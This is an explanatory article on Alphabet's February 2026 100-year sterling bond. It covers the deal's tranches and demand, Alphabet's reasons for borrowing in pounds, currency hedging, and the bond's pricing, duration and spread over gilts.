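# Alphabet's 100-year sterling bond of February 2026

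## What did Alphabet sell in February 2026?

On 10 February 2026 Alphabet, the parent company of Google, borrowed £1 billion by selling a century bond, a loan that is sold in pieces to investors and repaid after 100 years. Alphabet has until 13 February 2126 to repay it. Governments and institutions such as universities sell most century bonds. Companies seldom do, because a company can merge, fall behind or disappear long before the bond is due. No technology company had sold one since Motorola in 1997.

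Over two days, Alphabet sold bonds in dollars, sterling and Swiss francs worth a total of $31.51 billion, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet sells rare 100-year bond to fund AI expansion as spending surges*. The 100-year bond was worth about $1.4 billion, a little over 4% of the total. The other bonds mature between 2029 and 2066. Less than a week earlier, Alphabet had announced that its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) could reach $185 billion in 2026.

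### How a company bond works

Instead of borrowing from a single bank, a company can sell a bond, which divides the loan into identical pieces that investors can resell without the company's permission. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, describes a traditional corporate bond in *Conflicts of interest and associated conduct risks* as a debt security that an investor receives in exchange for a sum of money, the principal, which the company repays at maturity. The principal of Alphabet's century bond, which traders also call "par", is £1 billion, and the maturity date is 13 February 2126.

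Until then the company pays interest at a fixed yearly rate, called the coupon. Alphabet's is 6.125%, so an investor with £100,000 of the bond receives £6,125 every February, starting in 2027. On the full £1 billion of principal, Alphabet pays £61.25 million a year, which will total £6.125 billion if the bond runs its full term. The name "coupon" comes from the paper slips that bondholders once cut off and handed in for their interest. Alphabet's notes have no slips. Two clearing systems, Euroclear and Clearstream, keep electronic records of who owns how much, and a depositary holds the master document for them.

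The coupon is fixed, but the bond's price changes as investors trade it. They quote the price as a percentage of principal. If it falls to 90, a new buyer pays £90,000 for £100,000 of principal, still receives £6,125 a year, and earns about 6.8% instead of 6.125%. That return is the yield to maturity, the single discount rate at which the present value of all remaining payments equals the price. Yield falls when the price rises, and rises when the price falls. Alphabet's bond yielded a little over 6% at the sale, close to its coupon, because buyers paid close to par.

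Investors usually compare the yield on a sterling company bond with the yield on a gilt, which is a UK government bond. The gap between the two is the spread, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Martin and Vossos (2026), in *Alphabet set to raise almost US$32 bil debt in intense AI race*, gave the century bond's spread as 120 basis points. The gilt yield and the spread can move for different reasons. If gilt yields rise and the spread stays the same, Alphabet's bond loses value even though investors' view of Alphabet hasn't changed.

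Investors also differ in how long they want to lend. A fund manager may want the money back in three years, while a pension fund may be happy to wait for decades. Large borrowers therefore often sell several bonds with different maturities, called tranches, in one deal. Alphabet's sterling deal had five tranches.

Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan ran the sale of the sterling bonds, with Barclays, HSBC and NatWest alongside them. In a bond sale, the banks suggest a price and collect orders from investors. The running total of those orders is called the order book. According to GlobalCapital's *The killer app to end order inflation*, the opening terms are generous to investors, and the banks tighten them as orders build up. For a bond, this mostly means lowering the spread. The banks tell investors about each change so that they can raise, cut or cancel their orders. The process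 takes a few hours, and at the end the banks fix the terms and share out the bonds.

### Two days of selling

Alphabet was still selling dollar bonds when news of its 100-year sterling bond came out. On the afternoon of Monday 9 February, Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Plans Tech's First 100-Year Bond Since Dot-Com Era* (2026) reported that the company was planning the bond and four other sterling tranches, possibly for the next day. The dollar sale finished that evening. It raised $20 billion instead of the $15 billion first expected and was Alphabet's largest dollar bond sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026). *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026), from Alphabet's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, lists the seven tranches. The shortest is $2.5 billion due in 2029, with a coupon of 3.7%, and the longest is a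 40-year tranche of $1.75 billion due in 2066, with a coupon of 5.75%.

On Tuesday 10 February, Alphabet sold its first bonds in sterling and Swiss francs. Both deals grew during the day. The Gulf Times (2026) at one point reported £4.5 billion for the sterling deal and at least CHF 2.45 billion for the Swiss one, but the final amounts were £5.5 billion and CHF 3.055 billion (Cleary Gottlieb, *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances*, 2026). The 100-year sterling tranche also grew, from the £750 million expected in TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push* to £1 billion. The Swiss bonds have five maturities, the longest in 2051, so sterling was the only currency in which Alphabet borrowed for 100 years.

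Alphabet sold almost $32 billion of bonds in under 24 hours, as the press reported, but the cash took longer to arrive. Alphabet and the sterling buyers agreed terms on 10 February. They exchanged money for bonds three London business days later, on Friday 13 February, which is why the century bond matures on a 13 February. Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, confirms that the sterling and dollar sales both closed that day. Cleary Gottlieb reported that the Swiss sale was expected to close around 3 March. None of the three sales depended on the others, so a failure in the dollar or Swiss market would not have undone the century bond.

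The same notice lists the sterling tranches. The last column is the coupon multiplied by the amount.

| Year due | Approximate length | Amount | Coupon | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 years | £750 million | 4.125% | £30.9 million |
| 2032 | 6 years | £1.25 billion | 4.625% | £57.8 million |
| 2041 | 15 years | £1.25 billion | 5.500% | £68.8 million |
| 2058 | 32 years | £1.25 billion | 5.875% | £73.4 million |
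| 2126 | 100 years | £1 billion | 6.125% | £61.3 million |

Alphabet did not offer the bond to retail investors in the United Kingdom or the European Economic Area. Its *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2026), which the banks gave to investors before pricing, defines the target market as professional clients and "eligible counterparties", a regulatory category that includes banks, insurers and funds. It sets the smallest holding at £100,000, with larger holdings in steps of £1,000. Alphabet kept the right to raise the total above £1 billion later by issuing more of the same bond on the same terms, without asking the existing holders.

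### How much demand was there?

Investors placed £30 billion of orders for the whole sterling deal, including £9.5 billion for the £1 billion century bond, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Capital Brief's *Alphabet seeks to raise USD11b from additional bond sales*. GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026) puts the sterling total at just under £30 billion. Orders for the century bond were nine and a half times the amount on sale, compared with about four and a half times for the other four tranches combined, which had roughly £20 billion of orders for £4.5 billion of bonds.

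The dollar deal drew more than $100 billion of orders for $20 billion of bonds. That ratio of five to one was high but not unique to Alphabet. Martin and Vossos noted that the software company Oracle had recently drawn $129 billion of orders for $25 billion of bonds.

These totals overstate how much investors were ready to spend, mainly because funds inflate their orders. A fund that wants £10 million of a popular bond, and expects the banks to fill only a fifth of each order, will ask for £50 million. Other funds do the same, so each comes to expect an even smaller share and makes its next order bigger still. GlobalCapital's *I like big books and I cannot lie* treats the practice as an open secret. The banks could stop this by filling every order in full, but investors would then sell the surplus and the price of the borrower's bonds would slump. The banks also have some use for an inflated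 order book, since they can advertise it.

Timing also inflates the order totals. Many orders arrive while the terms are still generous, and some investors leave once the banks tighten them. GlobalCapital's *Waiting for the drop* reports that Yorkshire Building Society, a British mortgage lender, lost a quarter of its orders this way. Orders for a €10 billion Spanish government bond reached €130 billion and then shrank to €55 billion. A total reported at the peak can therefore be more than double the final one. The $100 billion reported for Alphabet's dollar deal is a peak figure, according to the Gulf Times, which gave it as the size of the order book "at its peak". It is unclear from the reports whether the £9.5 billion was counted before or after the last tightening.

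Before sharing out the bonds, banks go through the final order book and remove orders that look inflated, which the trade calls scrubbing. The International Capital Market Association, the trade body for this market, concedes in its *Primary Market Handbook* (2022) that a scrubbed book may still contain inflated orders. The handbook also explains that investors can't rely on getting the same fraction of whatever they ask for, because banks may favour long-term holders who have followed the company or its industry and have no record of "flipping", or quickly reselling new bonds for a profit.

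The nine-and-a-half-fold figure is good evidence that more investors wanted the century bond than could have it, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much more Alphabet could have sold at the same price. The increase in the tranche's size from an expected £750 million to £1 billion is stronger evidence of demand, because investors actually paid for the extra £250 million.

Nick Hayes, a fund manager at AXA IM, told City AM in *Google's 100-year bond 'plays into' AI bubble fears* that the £30 billion of orders for Alphabet's bonds exceeded all the senior sterling bonds that companies issued in 2025. (Senior bonds are ordinary company debt, which ranks ahead of subordinated debt if the company fails.) His comparison overstates the size of the deal because investors inflate their orders, while the 2025 figure counts bonds actually sold. If companies sold less than £30 billion in 2025, the £5.5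 billion that Alphabet sold in one day was equal to more than 18% of that year's supply.

### What was a record, and what wasn't

The sterling and Swiss franc deals, each taken as a whole, were the largest corporate bond sales ever in their currencies. The sterling deal was much larger than the previous record, which Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026) gives as a £3 billion sale in 2016 by National Grid, the British energy network company. GlobalCapital called Alphabet's deal the largest in sterling by any borrower other than the UK government, and said it also had the largest order book.

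Alphabet narrowly broke the Swiss franc record, raising CHF 55 million, or less than 2%, more than the CHF 3 billion that the drug company Roche raised in 2022. Amazon fell short of Alphabet's total when it sold its first Swiss franc bonds in May 2026. Bloomberg Tax reported in *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* (2026) that Amazon raised CHF 2.82 billion.

At £1 billion, the century bond was smaller than three of the other four sterling tranches, and other borrowers had sold 100-year sterling bonds before. The dollar deal was Alphabet's largest, but Oracle had completed a bigger sale shortly before.

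### Where the bond is listed

Alphabet's term sheet, the short document that fixes the bond's final terms, lists the century bond on the Nasdaq Bond Exchange in the United States. Some reports place it on the London Stock Exchange instead. For example, *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure* (Lyon, 2026) said that Alphabet had raised the money on the London exchange's corporate bond market. The mistake is easy to make because the bond is in sterling, three British banks were among its sellers, and British pension funds and insurers were among its natural buyers, but a bond's currency doesn't determine where the borrower lists it.

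Alphabet's other filings are consistent with this. In the preliminary prospectus, Alphabet said it would apply to list all five sterling tranches on Nasdaq, expected trading there to begin within 30 days of issue, and could end the listing at any time. The century bond was not yet among the listed securities on the cover of the notice of 13 February. In May 2026, Alphabet listed its "6.125% Senior Notes due 2126" under Nasdaq on the cover of a notice about a sale of yen bonds.

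## Why did Alphabet borrow for 100 years, and why in pounds?

Alphabet did not need £1 billion to pay its bills. It held $126.8 billion in cash and easily sold securities at the end of 2025, according to its annual report (Alphabet, 2026). Its operations brought in $164.7 billion of cash that year, up from $125.3 billion in 2024, and it had $10 billion in unused credit lines.

Alphabet's debt was small next to those sums but growing fast. Long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion during 2025, when the company sold $22.5 billion of dollar bonds and €13.25 billion of euro bonds. It still earned $4.3 billion in interest on its investments that year, far more than the roughly $1.2 billion it owed on its borrowings.

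Alphabet's capital expenditure was also growing, from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025. In its results of 4 February, Alphabet (2026) said it expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. Even the low end of that range was more than the cash its operations produced in 2025.

### Why borrow with $127 billion in hand?

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. Alphabet had $73.3 billion of it in 2025 and spent almost all of it on share buybacks ($45.7 billion), dividends ($10 billion) and employees' share awards ($14.2 billion, mostly in tax). It had also agreed to buy Wiz, a cloud security company, for $32 billion, and Intersect, which builds energy and data centre infrastructure, for $4.8 billion plus its debts.

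The table is a rough budget for 2026, assuming that operations bring in as much cash as in 2025 and that Alphabet keeps up its payments to shareholders.

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | +164.7 |
| Capital expenditure, middle of the planned range | −180.0 |
| Share buybacks and dividends | −55.8 |
| Payments on employees' share awards | −14.2 |
| Wiz and Intersect | −36.8 |
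| Shortfall | −122.1 |

On those assumptions, Alphabet could have got through 2026 without borrowing, but it would have ended the year with about $5 billion of its $126.8 billion left. The assumption about operating cash is pessimistic. If that cash grew by 31%, as it did in 2025, the shortfall would be about $70 billion. Alphabet could also cut its buybacks, and had already started to. It bought $5.5 billion of its shares in the last quarter of 2025, down from $15.6 billion a year earlier.

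So Alphabet was borrowing to keep its reserve, and the next quarter's accounts fit this. By the end of March 2026 it had paid for both acquisitions, yet Alphabet (2026) still reported $126.8 billion of cash and securities, within $3 million of the December figure, while long-term debt had risen by $31 billion. Money is interchangeable, so nobody can say that the bonds paid for Wiz, but without them the reserve would have been about a quarter smaller. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Anat Ashkenazi told analysts that the company weighs its cash flow and balance sheet when deciding how much to invest, and wants to stay in "a very healthy financial position".

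### Lenders outside the dollar market

A company that expects to borrow repeatedly has to consider how much more its lenders can lend it. Funds usually limit their exposure to any single issuer, as Alphabet does with its own investments. Once the big dollar funds are near their limits, a borrower has to offer a higher yield to attract more money.

Several technology companies were trying to borrow from the same dollar funds at once. The Gulf Times cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, would borrow $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025. Alphabet had sold $17.5 billion of dollar bonds in November, three months before its $20 billion sale in February. An investor quoted in Swissinfo's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* was not surprised that one hyperscaler's new bonds could push up the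 spread on another's recent ones.

Sterling lenders had much more room for technology debt. Technology companies made up less than 5% of Bloomberg's indexes of company bonds in sterling, euros and Swiss francs, according to the same article, so a fund that tracked the sterling market owned little of their debt. Bankers also saw an advantage in selling bonds early, while investors had few similar ones to choose from. Gordon Kerr, a strategist at the rating agency KBRA, told Bloomberg that Alphabet was trying to reach every possible type of lender, TechRepublic reported.

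This explains why Alphabet sold bonds in sterling, but it applies equally to the Swiss francs it borrowed on the same day. Sterling was particularly attractive for very long bonds because British pension funds and insurers want to buy them. Swissinfo described sterling as a "go-to market" for borrowers selling such bonds.

### Debt as a hedge

Alphabet reports its results in dollars but earned 52% of its 2025 revenue outside the United States. It lists the pound among its main currency exposures but doesn't report British revenue separately, including it in the $117.2 billion from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. When the pound falls, Alphabet's British income is worth fewer dollars.

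Sterling debt offsets part of that loss. Suppose the pound falls 10%, from $1.40 to $1.26. The yearly interest on the century bond is still £61.25 million, but its cost in dollars falls from $85.8 million to $77.2 million. If Alphabet pays the interest out of British income, it doesn't need to convert any currency. If the pound rises, the interest costs more dollars, but Alphabet's British income also rises in dollar terms, by enough to cover the increase. A company with no sterling income would be gambling on the exchange rate. Bahceli, reporting for Reuters in June 2026, gave this kind of hedging as one reason large technology companies borrow abroad.

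Alphabet also hedges with contracts. A forward fixes the exchange rate for a future date, and an option gives the right to exchange at a set rate. In a cross-currency swap, two parties exchange, say, pounds for dollars, pay each other interest in the currency they received, and swap the original sums back at the end. Alphabet could use a swap to effectively turn its sterling bond into dollar debt, but swaps rarely run for close to 100 years.

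The annual report describes two main uses of these tools. Alphabet protects its expected foreign revenue with forwards and options that last no more than 24 months, far less than the bond's 100-year term. It also protects the value of its foreign subsidiaries, partly by using foreign debt as a hedge. If the pound rises, a British subsidiary is worth more in dollars, but a sterling debt costs more to repay. By formally designating the debt as a hedge, Alphabet can record both changes in the same part of its accounts and keep them out of its yearly profit. Alphabet had no foreign-currency debt at the end of 2024. A year later, it had designated $15.4 billion of such debt as a hedge, all in euros.

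Alphabet doesn't disclose how it treats the century bond, but its totals provide some evidence. At the end of March 2026 it owed $7.3 billion in sterling and $3.8 billion in francs, yet the debt it had designated as a hedge had risen by only $4.2 billion, to $19.6 billion. It therefore hadn't designated a large part of its foreign debt as a hedge. That part may be unhedged, or it may be covered by other contracts, since Alphabet also held $52 billion of currency derivatives that it had not designated as hedges. The designated debt reached $23.8 billion by the end of June, according to Alphabet (2026).

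### Was sterling cheaper?

Alphabet's own bonds carried higher interest rates in sterling than in dollars, although some reports gave lower rates as a reason for choosing sterling. Euronews (2026) reported that sterling rates were below dollar rates, and DIGIT repeated a banker's comment to the Financial Times that a century bond cost less in sterling because dollar rates were higher. Alphabet sold bonds due in 2029 in all three currencies, so their short-term rates can be compared fairly.

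| Currency | Coupon on the bond due 2029 | Longest bond | Rate on the longest bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 3.7% | 40 years | 5.794% (yield) |
| Sterling | 4.125% | 100 years | 6.050% (yield) |
| Swiss franc | 0.427% | 25 years | 1.8675% (coupon) |

Sterling was the most expensive of the three at both short and long maturities. The difference in length doesn't explain the gap with the dollar, because Alphabet's 32-year sterling bond has a coupon of 5.875% and its 40-year dollar bond only 5.75%. The banker may have meant only that a 100-year dollar bond would have cost more than the sterling one. That is plausible, given who buys very long sterling bonds, but Alphabet sold no 100-year dollar bond to compare it with.

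Alphabet didn't borrow everything in Swiss francs, even though they had the lowest rate in the table, because a borrower has to repay in the currency it borrowed, and exchange rates move. Suppose a company takes out two three-year loans of equal value, one in dollars at 3.7% and one in francs at 0.427%, and pays all the interest at the end. For every 100 borrowed, it owes 111.5 on the dollar loan and 101.3 on the franc loan. If the franc gains about 10% against the dollar in those three years, the two loans cost the same, and if it gains more, the franc loan costs more.

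Alphabet could remove the risk by fixing the exchange rate in advance, but it would then lose most of the saving. Banks set forward exchange rates according to the gap in interest rates between two currencies. Otherwise anyone could borrow francs cheaply, lend the money in dollars, lock in the rate for changing it back, and collect a certain profit. Francs for delivery in three years therefore cost more than francs today, by roughly the interest saved. Sterling interest rates are higher, so the pound is slightly cheaper at the forward rate, which helps offset the extra interest.

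A useful comparison would need the cost of each bond after hedging into a single currency, which Alphabet's accounts don't include. The accounts list effective interest rates, which take account of how much money Alphabet actually received. The highest are 5.84% for the dollar bonds, 6.19% for sterling and 1.90% for francs, but these are still rates in three different currencies. The choice of currency matters less for the part of the debt that Alphabet repays from foreign income, because it can repay that debt with income in the same currency.

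### The case for 100 years

A long bond spares the borrower from finding new lenders. When a bond matures, companies usually replace it with another, at whatever yield investors then demand. If Alphabet had raised the £1 billion with a ten-year bond and wanted to keep the money for a century, it would have had to refinance nine times. Any of those dates could fall in a financial crisis or a bad year for Alphabet. A rise of two percentage points in its borrowing rate would add £20 million to its annual interest bill.

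Alphabet paid little to avoid this. The century bond's coupon is 0.25 percentage points higher than that of the 32-year bond it sold the same day, which adds £2.5 million a year on £1 billion. In return, Alphabet can keep the money for another 68 years. It had already sold a 50-year dollar bond in November 2025, the longest that any technology company issued in that currency that year, according to DIGIT.

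Fixing a 6% rate for 100 years is a good deal only if rates don't fall much. The dollar bonds Alphabet sold in 2020, some of which run until 2060, have coupons of no more than 2.25%. If yields drop back to such levels, Alphabet will be paying far more than it needs to. Under the preliminary prospectus, it can repay the century bond early, but until the last months of the term it must pay the greater of the full principal and a "make-whole" amount. That amount is designed to compensate holders for the interest they lose, so early repayment would save Alphabet little.

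Inflation helps the borrower. Alphabet owes a fixed £61.25 million of interest every year, while its revenue should tend to rise with prices. In today's money, a payment due in *t* years is worth its amount divided by (1 + *i*)^*t*, where *i* is the yearly inflation rate. After 50 years of 2% inflation, prices would be 2.69 times as high, so £61.25 million would buy what £22.8 million buys now.

| Years after the sale | Value of £61.25 million at 2% inflation | At 4% inflation |
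|---|---|---|
| 25 | £37.3 million | £23.0 million |
| 50 | £22.8 million | £8.6 million |
| 100 | £8.5 million | £1.2 million |

The principal shrinks in the same way. The £1 billion that Alphabet must repay in 2126 would be worth £138 million in today's money at 2% inflation, and just under £20 million at 4%.

Part of the 6% yield compensates lenders for the inflation they expect. Alphabet's cost after inflation is about 4% a year if inflation averages 2%, about 2% if it averages 4%, and the full 6% if prices stay flat for a century. Alphabet gains at the lenders' expense only if inflation turns out higher than they assumed when they bought the bond, and the long term gives that difference more time to build up.

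Tax lowers the cost further, because a company can generally deduct interest, but not dividends, from its taxable profit. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the yearly interest of £61.25 million costs Alphabet about £48.4 million after tax. This is a reason to sell bonds instead of shares, but it gives little reason to choose a 100-year bond over a five-year one, since Alphabet would get the same deduction on both.

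### Six-year servers and 100-year debt

The most common objection to the bond is that Alphabet is spending the money on machines that will be scrap by the mid-2030s. Alphabet generally depreciates its servers and network equipment over six years, meaning it spreads their cost over that expected life, and its data centre and office buildings over seven to 40 years. If it replaces its servers every six years, it will do so 16 times before the bond falls due. Even the longest-lasting buildings of 2026 will be fully depreciated about 60 years before then.

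On Alphabet's earnings call, Ashkenazi said about 60% of the company's investment went into servers and 40% into "long duration assets", meaning data centres and networking equipment. She expected a similar split in 2026 and noted that a building might last 40 years or longer. The 40% figure overstates the long-lived share, since Alphabet depreciates its network equipment as fast as its servers. Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* mentions a wish to match long-term debt to long-term investment in data centres, but that argument can justify a 30- or 40-year bond at most, because only the land under the buildings could be expected to last until 2126.

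Matching the term of a debt to the life of an asset matters most when income from the asset has to repay the debt. A developer who borrows against a single data centre should repay the loan before the building is obsolete, because the lender has nothing else to rely on. Alphabet as a whole owes the century bond, so repayment does not depend on a single data centre. In 2025, advertising brought in 73% of Alphabet's revenue, and the company's operations took under five hours, on average, to produce enough cash to cover a year's interest on the bond.

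Alphabet committed the proceeds only to "general corporate purposes, which may include the repayment of outstanding debt". It can pool the £1 billion with the dollars and francs it borrowed and spend it on data centres, an acquisition or its own shares. The press generally described the sale as funding for AI. That is a fair inference from the spending plan, but lenders can't require Alphabet to spend the money that way. The century bond would cover less than 1% of the planned spending for 2026, and most of Alphabet's other borrowing at the time matures much sooner. Alphabet gives the average maturity as 15 years for the February dollar bonds, ten for the Swiss franc bonds and 31 for the sterling bonds.

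The objection still has some force, because Alphabet would owe interest long after the servers wore out. If it spent the whole £1 billion on servers, they would lose about £167 million of value a year for six years. To cover that loss and the interest, they would need to earn about £228 million a year after running costs. Alphabet would then recover the £1 billion by the time the servers wore out and could replace them without borrowing again. If the servers earned less, its other businesses would have to make up the difference, with 94 years still left on the bond.

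The difference would barely be noticeable for a single bond of this size, but it would be if the whole spending plan disappointed. If Alphabet spends 60% of $180 billion on servers, one year's purchases will add about $18 billion a year to its depreciation, nearly as much as the $21.1 billion it recorded on all its property and equipment in 2025.

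## How was a 100-year promise priced?

The banks started from a gilt that yielded 4.850% and added the spread they had agreed with investors, 120 basis points, to reach 6.050%. Gilt yields assume interest is paid twice a year, but Alphabet's bond pays once a year, so the banks converted 6.050% to an annual yield by compounding two half-years at 3.025%, which gives 6.142%. They set the coupon just below that, at 6.125% (all five sterling coupons are multiples of an eighth of a percentage point). For a bond with that coupon to yield 6.142%, its price had to be 99.732, so an investor paid £99,732 for £100,000 of principal.

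### From a yield to a price

A pound due next year is worth less than a pound today, because today's pound can earn interest in the meantime. At a yield of 6.142%, £1 grows to just over £1.06 in a year, so £1 due in a year is worth about 94p now. For a payment due in two years the investor divides by 1.06142 twice, and for a payment due in 100 years, 100 times. The price of the bond is the sum of all its payments after this discounting:

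P = C/(1 + y) + C/(1 + y)^2 + … + C/(1 + y)^100 + 100/(1 + y)^100

Here P is the price and C the yearly coupon, both per £100 of principal, and y is the annual yield as a decimal. The exponents are whole numbers because buyers paid on 13 February 2026 and Alphabet pays interest every 13 February. The coupons form a geometric series, so the sum shortens to:

P = (C/y) × (1 − d) + 100 × d, where d = 1/(1 + y)^100

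The yield before rounding is 6.1415%, so the discount factor d is 0.002579 and the coupon divided by the yield, C/y, is 99.731. The hundred coupons are then worth £99.474 and the principal £0.258, which add up to the issue price of £99.732.

Alphabet's promise to repay £1 billion in 2126 was worth roughly £2.6 million on the day of the sale, or about 26p of every £100 that investors paid. Most of the price comes from interest that Alphabet will pay in the first few decades.

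| Payments per £100 of principal | Amount Alphabet pays | Value at the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Interest, years 1–10 | £61.25 | £44.78 |
| Interest, years 11–20 | £61.25 | £24.67 |
| Interest, years 21–30 | £61.25 | £13.59 |
| Interest, years 31–50 | £122.50 | £11.62 |
| Interest, years 51–100 | £306.25 | £4.81 |
| Principal, year 100 | £100.00 | £0.26 |
| Total | £712.50 | £99.73 |

Payments due after year 30 make up about 17% of the price, and those due after year 50 about 5%. A bond that paid £6.125 a year forever and never repaid the principal would be worth £99.731 at the same yield, less than a tenth of a penny below the price of Alphabet's bond.

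These shares depend on using one discount rate for all 100 years, as the yield to maturity does. Investors may discount distant years at a different rate. At 4% a year, for instance, £100 due in 2126 would be worth £1.98 today instead of 26p. No one can tell from the price alone how a buyer divided it between near and far payments.

### How sensitive is the price to interest rates?

Bond investors measure this sensitivity with modified duration, roughly the percentage fall in a bond's price when its yield rises by one percentage point. To calculate it, they average the times until each payment, weighting each by that payment's share of the bond's price, and divide by 1 + y, where y is the yield. The result equals −(1/P) × dP/dy, where P is the price. For the century bond, the weighted average time is 17.2 years and the modified duration is 16.2.

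That is low for a 100-year bond. Alphabet's 32-year bond, due in 2058, has a modified duration of about 14, so 68 more years of payments add only about two. Some much shorter gilts are far more sensitive to changes in yields. In *We need to talk about the 61s*, Burrows, a fund manager at M&G, gave a duration of 29 for a gilt due in 2061, 65 years before Alphabet's bond, and pointed to its 0.5% coupon. The holder of that gilt gets very little until the government repays the principal, while Alphabet's lenders collect more than £6 a year per £100 lent.

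Duration is accurate only for small changes, because the relationship between price and yield is a curve. Convexity measures the bend, and is (1/P) × d²P/dy². For the century bond it is about 520, against about 315 for the 2058 bond. The two measures together give a better estimate:

Change in price ≈ −duration × change in yield + ½ × convexity × (change in yield)^2

If the yield rises by one percentage point, the first term is a loss of 16.2% and the second a gain of 2.6%, for a net loss of 13.6%. If the yield falls by one point, both terms are gains, totaling 18.8%. Repricing the bond with the full formula gives a loss of 14.0% and a gain of 19.3%. The table compares the two Alphabet bonds using full repricing, with a starting yield of 5.98% for the 2058 bond.

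| Change in yield | Century bond | 2058 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Down 2 points | +47.5% | +36.0% |
| Down 1 point | +19.3% | +15.9% |
| Up 1 point | −14.0% | −12.7% |
| Up 2 points | −24.6% | −23.0% |

The extra 68 years barely increase the losses when yields rise, but they add a good deal to the gains when yields fall. An investor who thought a one-point move in yields equally likely in either direction would expect to gain 2.7% from the century bond and 1.6% from the shorter one, before interest. Investors are therefore willing to accept a lower yield in exchange for convexity. The Daily Economy's *Why Do Investors Keep Buying Century Bonds?* describes portfolio managers who buy ultra-long debt for this reason and pair it with easily traded ten-year bonds, instead of buying maturities in between.

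GlobalCapital warned that the "extreme convexity" of a 100-year bond could hurt holders if rates rose even a little. The warning about rates is fair, but the loss would come from the bond's long duration, and convexity would reduce it. GlobalCapital's example, a 100-year Austrian government bond, shows how much the loss depends on the coupon. Austria sold that bond in 2017 at a yield of 2.112%, with a modified duration of more than 40. By February 2026 its yield had risen to 3.68% and its price had fallen to 58.60, a loss of about 41%. The same rise in yield, about 1.6 percentage points, would cut the price of Alphabet's bond by about 20%.

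A loss of that size would be painful even on a high-quality bond, and smaller losses don't require a crisis. Lyon reported that the bond had lost more than 7% of its value by July 2026. A rise in yield of just under half a percentage point is enough to cause that drop.

### 120 basis points over which gilt?

Press reports gave two correct figures for the bond's spread over gilts, each measured against a different gilt. Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026) put it at 1.2 percentage points and judged the debt "really cheap", because Americans with a 30-year mortgage pay a wider margin over government yields. City AM put it at 0.7 percentage points.

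No British government bond lasts 100 years, so the banks priced Alphabet's bond against the longest conventional gilt available, which has a coupon of 1.125% and matures in October 2073. Conventional gilts make fixed payments, while payments on index-linked gilts rise with inflation. City AM compared Alphabet's bond with the 30-year gilt, the usual benchmark for long-term British borrowing. Using a gilt due in 2057 gives a similar result.

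| Gilt | Gilt's yield | Century bond's yield | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.125% due 2073 | 4.850% | 6.050% | 120 basis points |
| 1.75% due 2057 | 5.291% | 6.050% | 76 basis points |

Gilt yields are quoted on a twice-yearly basis, so the comparison with Alphabet's bond has to use its 6.050% yield, which is calculated the same way. Using the annual yield of 6.142% would overstate the spread by about nine basis points.

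The choice of benchmark gilt does not change the interest Alphabet pays, but it affects how well the spread measures the risk of lending to Alphabet. A spread normally compensates lenders for the chance of default and for the difficulty of reselling a company's bond. If 44 of the 120 basis points exist only because the 2073 gilt has an unusually low yield, they reflect little of either risk.

The 2073 gilt is closer to the century bond in maturity, though it still falls due 52 years earlier. The 2057 gilt is closer in sensitivity to interest rates. When Alphabet sold the bond, modified duration was about 16 for the century bond, 19 for the 2057 gilt and 25 for the 2073 gilt. An investor who wanted to isolate the reward for lending to Alphabet, with interest-rate risk held equal, would therefore get closer by comparing the bond with the 2057 gilt.

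Even that is an approximation. Barry Jones, chief investment officer at the pensions consultancy Isio, told Gerrard of Pensions Expert that investors had "no equivalent risk-free asset" for measuring the credit spread. Gerrard's article wrongly says the longest gilts run for 30 years, when one matures in 2073, but Jones's point holds for a bond due in 2126. The sale did provide a market price. Tim Marklew, a partner at the consultancy LCP, told Gerrard that pension schemes had previously been guessing at the yield on a high-quality 100-year company bond.

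### Why the 2073 gilt yielded so little

Lenders usually want a higher yield for a longer loan, yet the government could borrow until 2073 for 0.44 percentage points less than it paid to borrow until 2057. The main reason is demand from British pension schemes, which owe payments decades ahead and buy long gilts so that their assets rise and fall in value with those debts. Aberdeen's *Ultra-long gilts are under pension scheme scrutiny* describes the 2073 gilt as the only instrument that hedges a payment due in 50 years. Funds that owe such payments therefore buy it almost regardless of the yield.

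Aberdeen measured the effect with zero-coupon rates, the yields on single payments due on a given date. In April 2025 the 50-year rate was nearly one percentage point below the 30-year rate, a gap that had historically been about 0.2 points. The gap looks smaller in the yields of gilts that pay interest, because the yield on the 2073 gilt also reflects the interest it pays before maturity.

The supply of this gilt is small. The UK Debt Management Office's *Quarterly Review* (2026) lists £11.1 billion of it at the end of March 2026, against £24.7 billion of the gilt due in 2071 and £31.5 billion of the one due in 2057. The office, which sells gilts for the Treasury, had added none for a year. Business Wire's *Issue of Debt*, a notice from April 2025, gives the same £11.1 billion. The office was also cutting back on long gilts in general, and in November 2025 it cancelled three planned auctions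 of long conventional gilts. According to the trade magazine IFR, 30-year debt made up about a tenth of the year's planned sales, whereas all long gilts together made up about a third in 2021.

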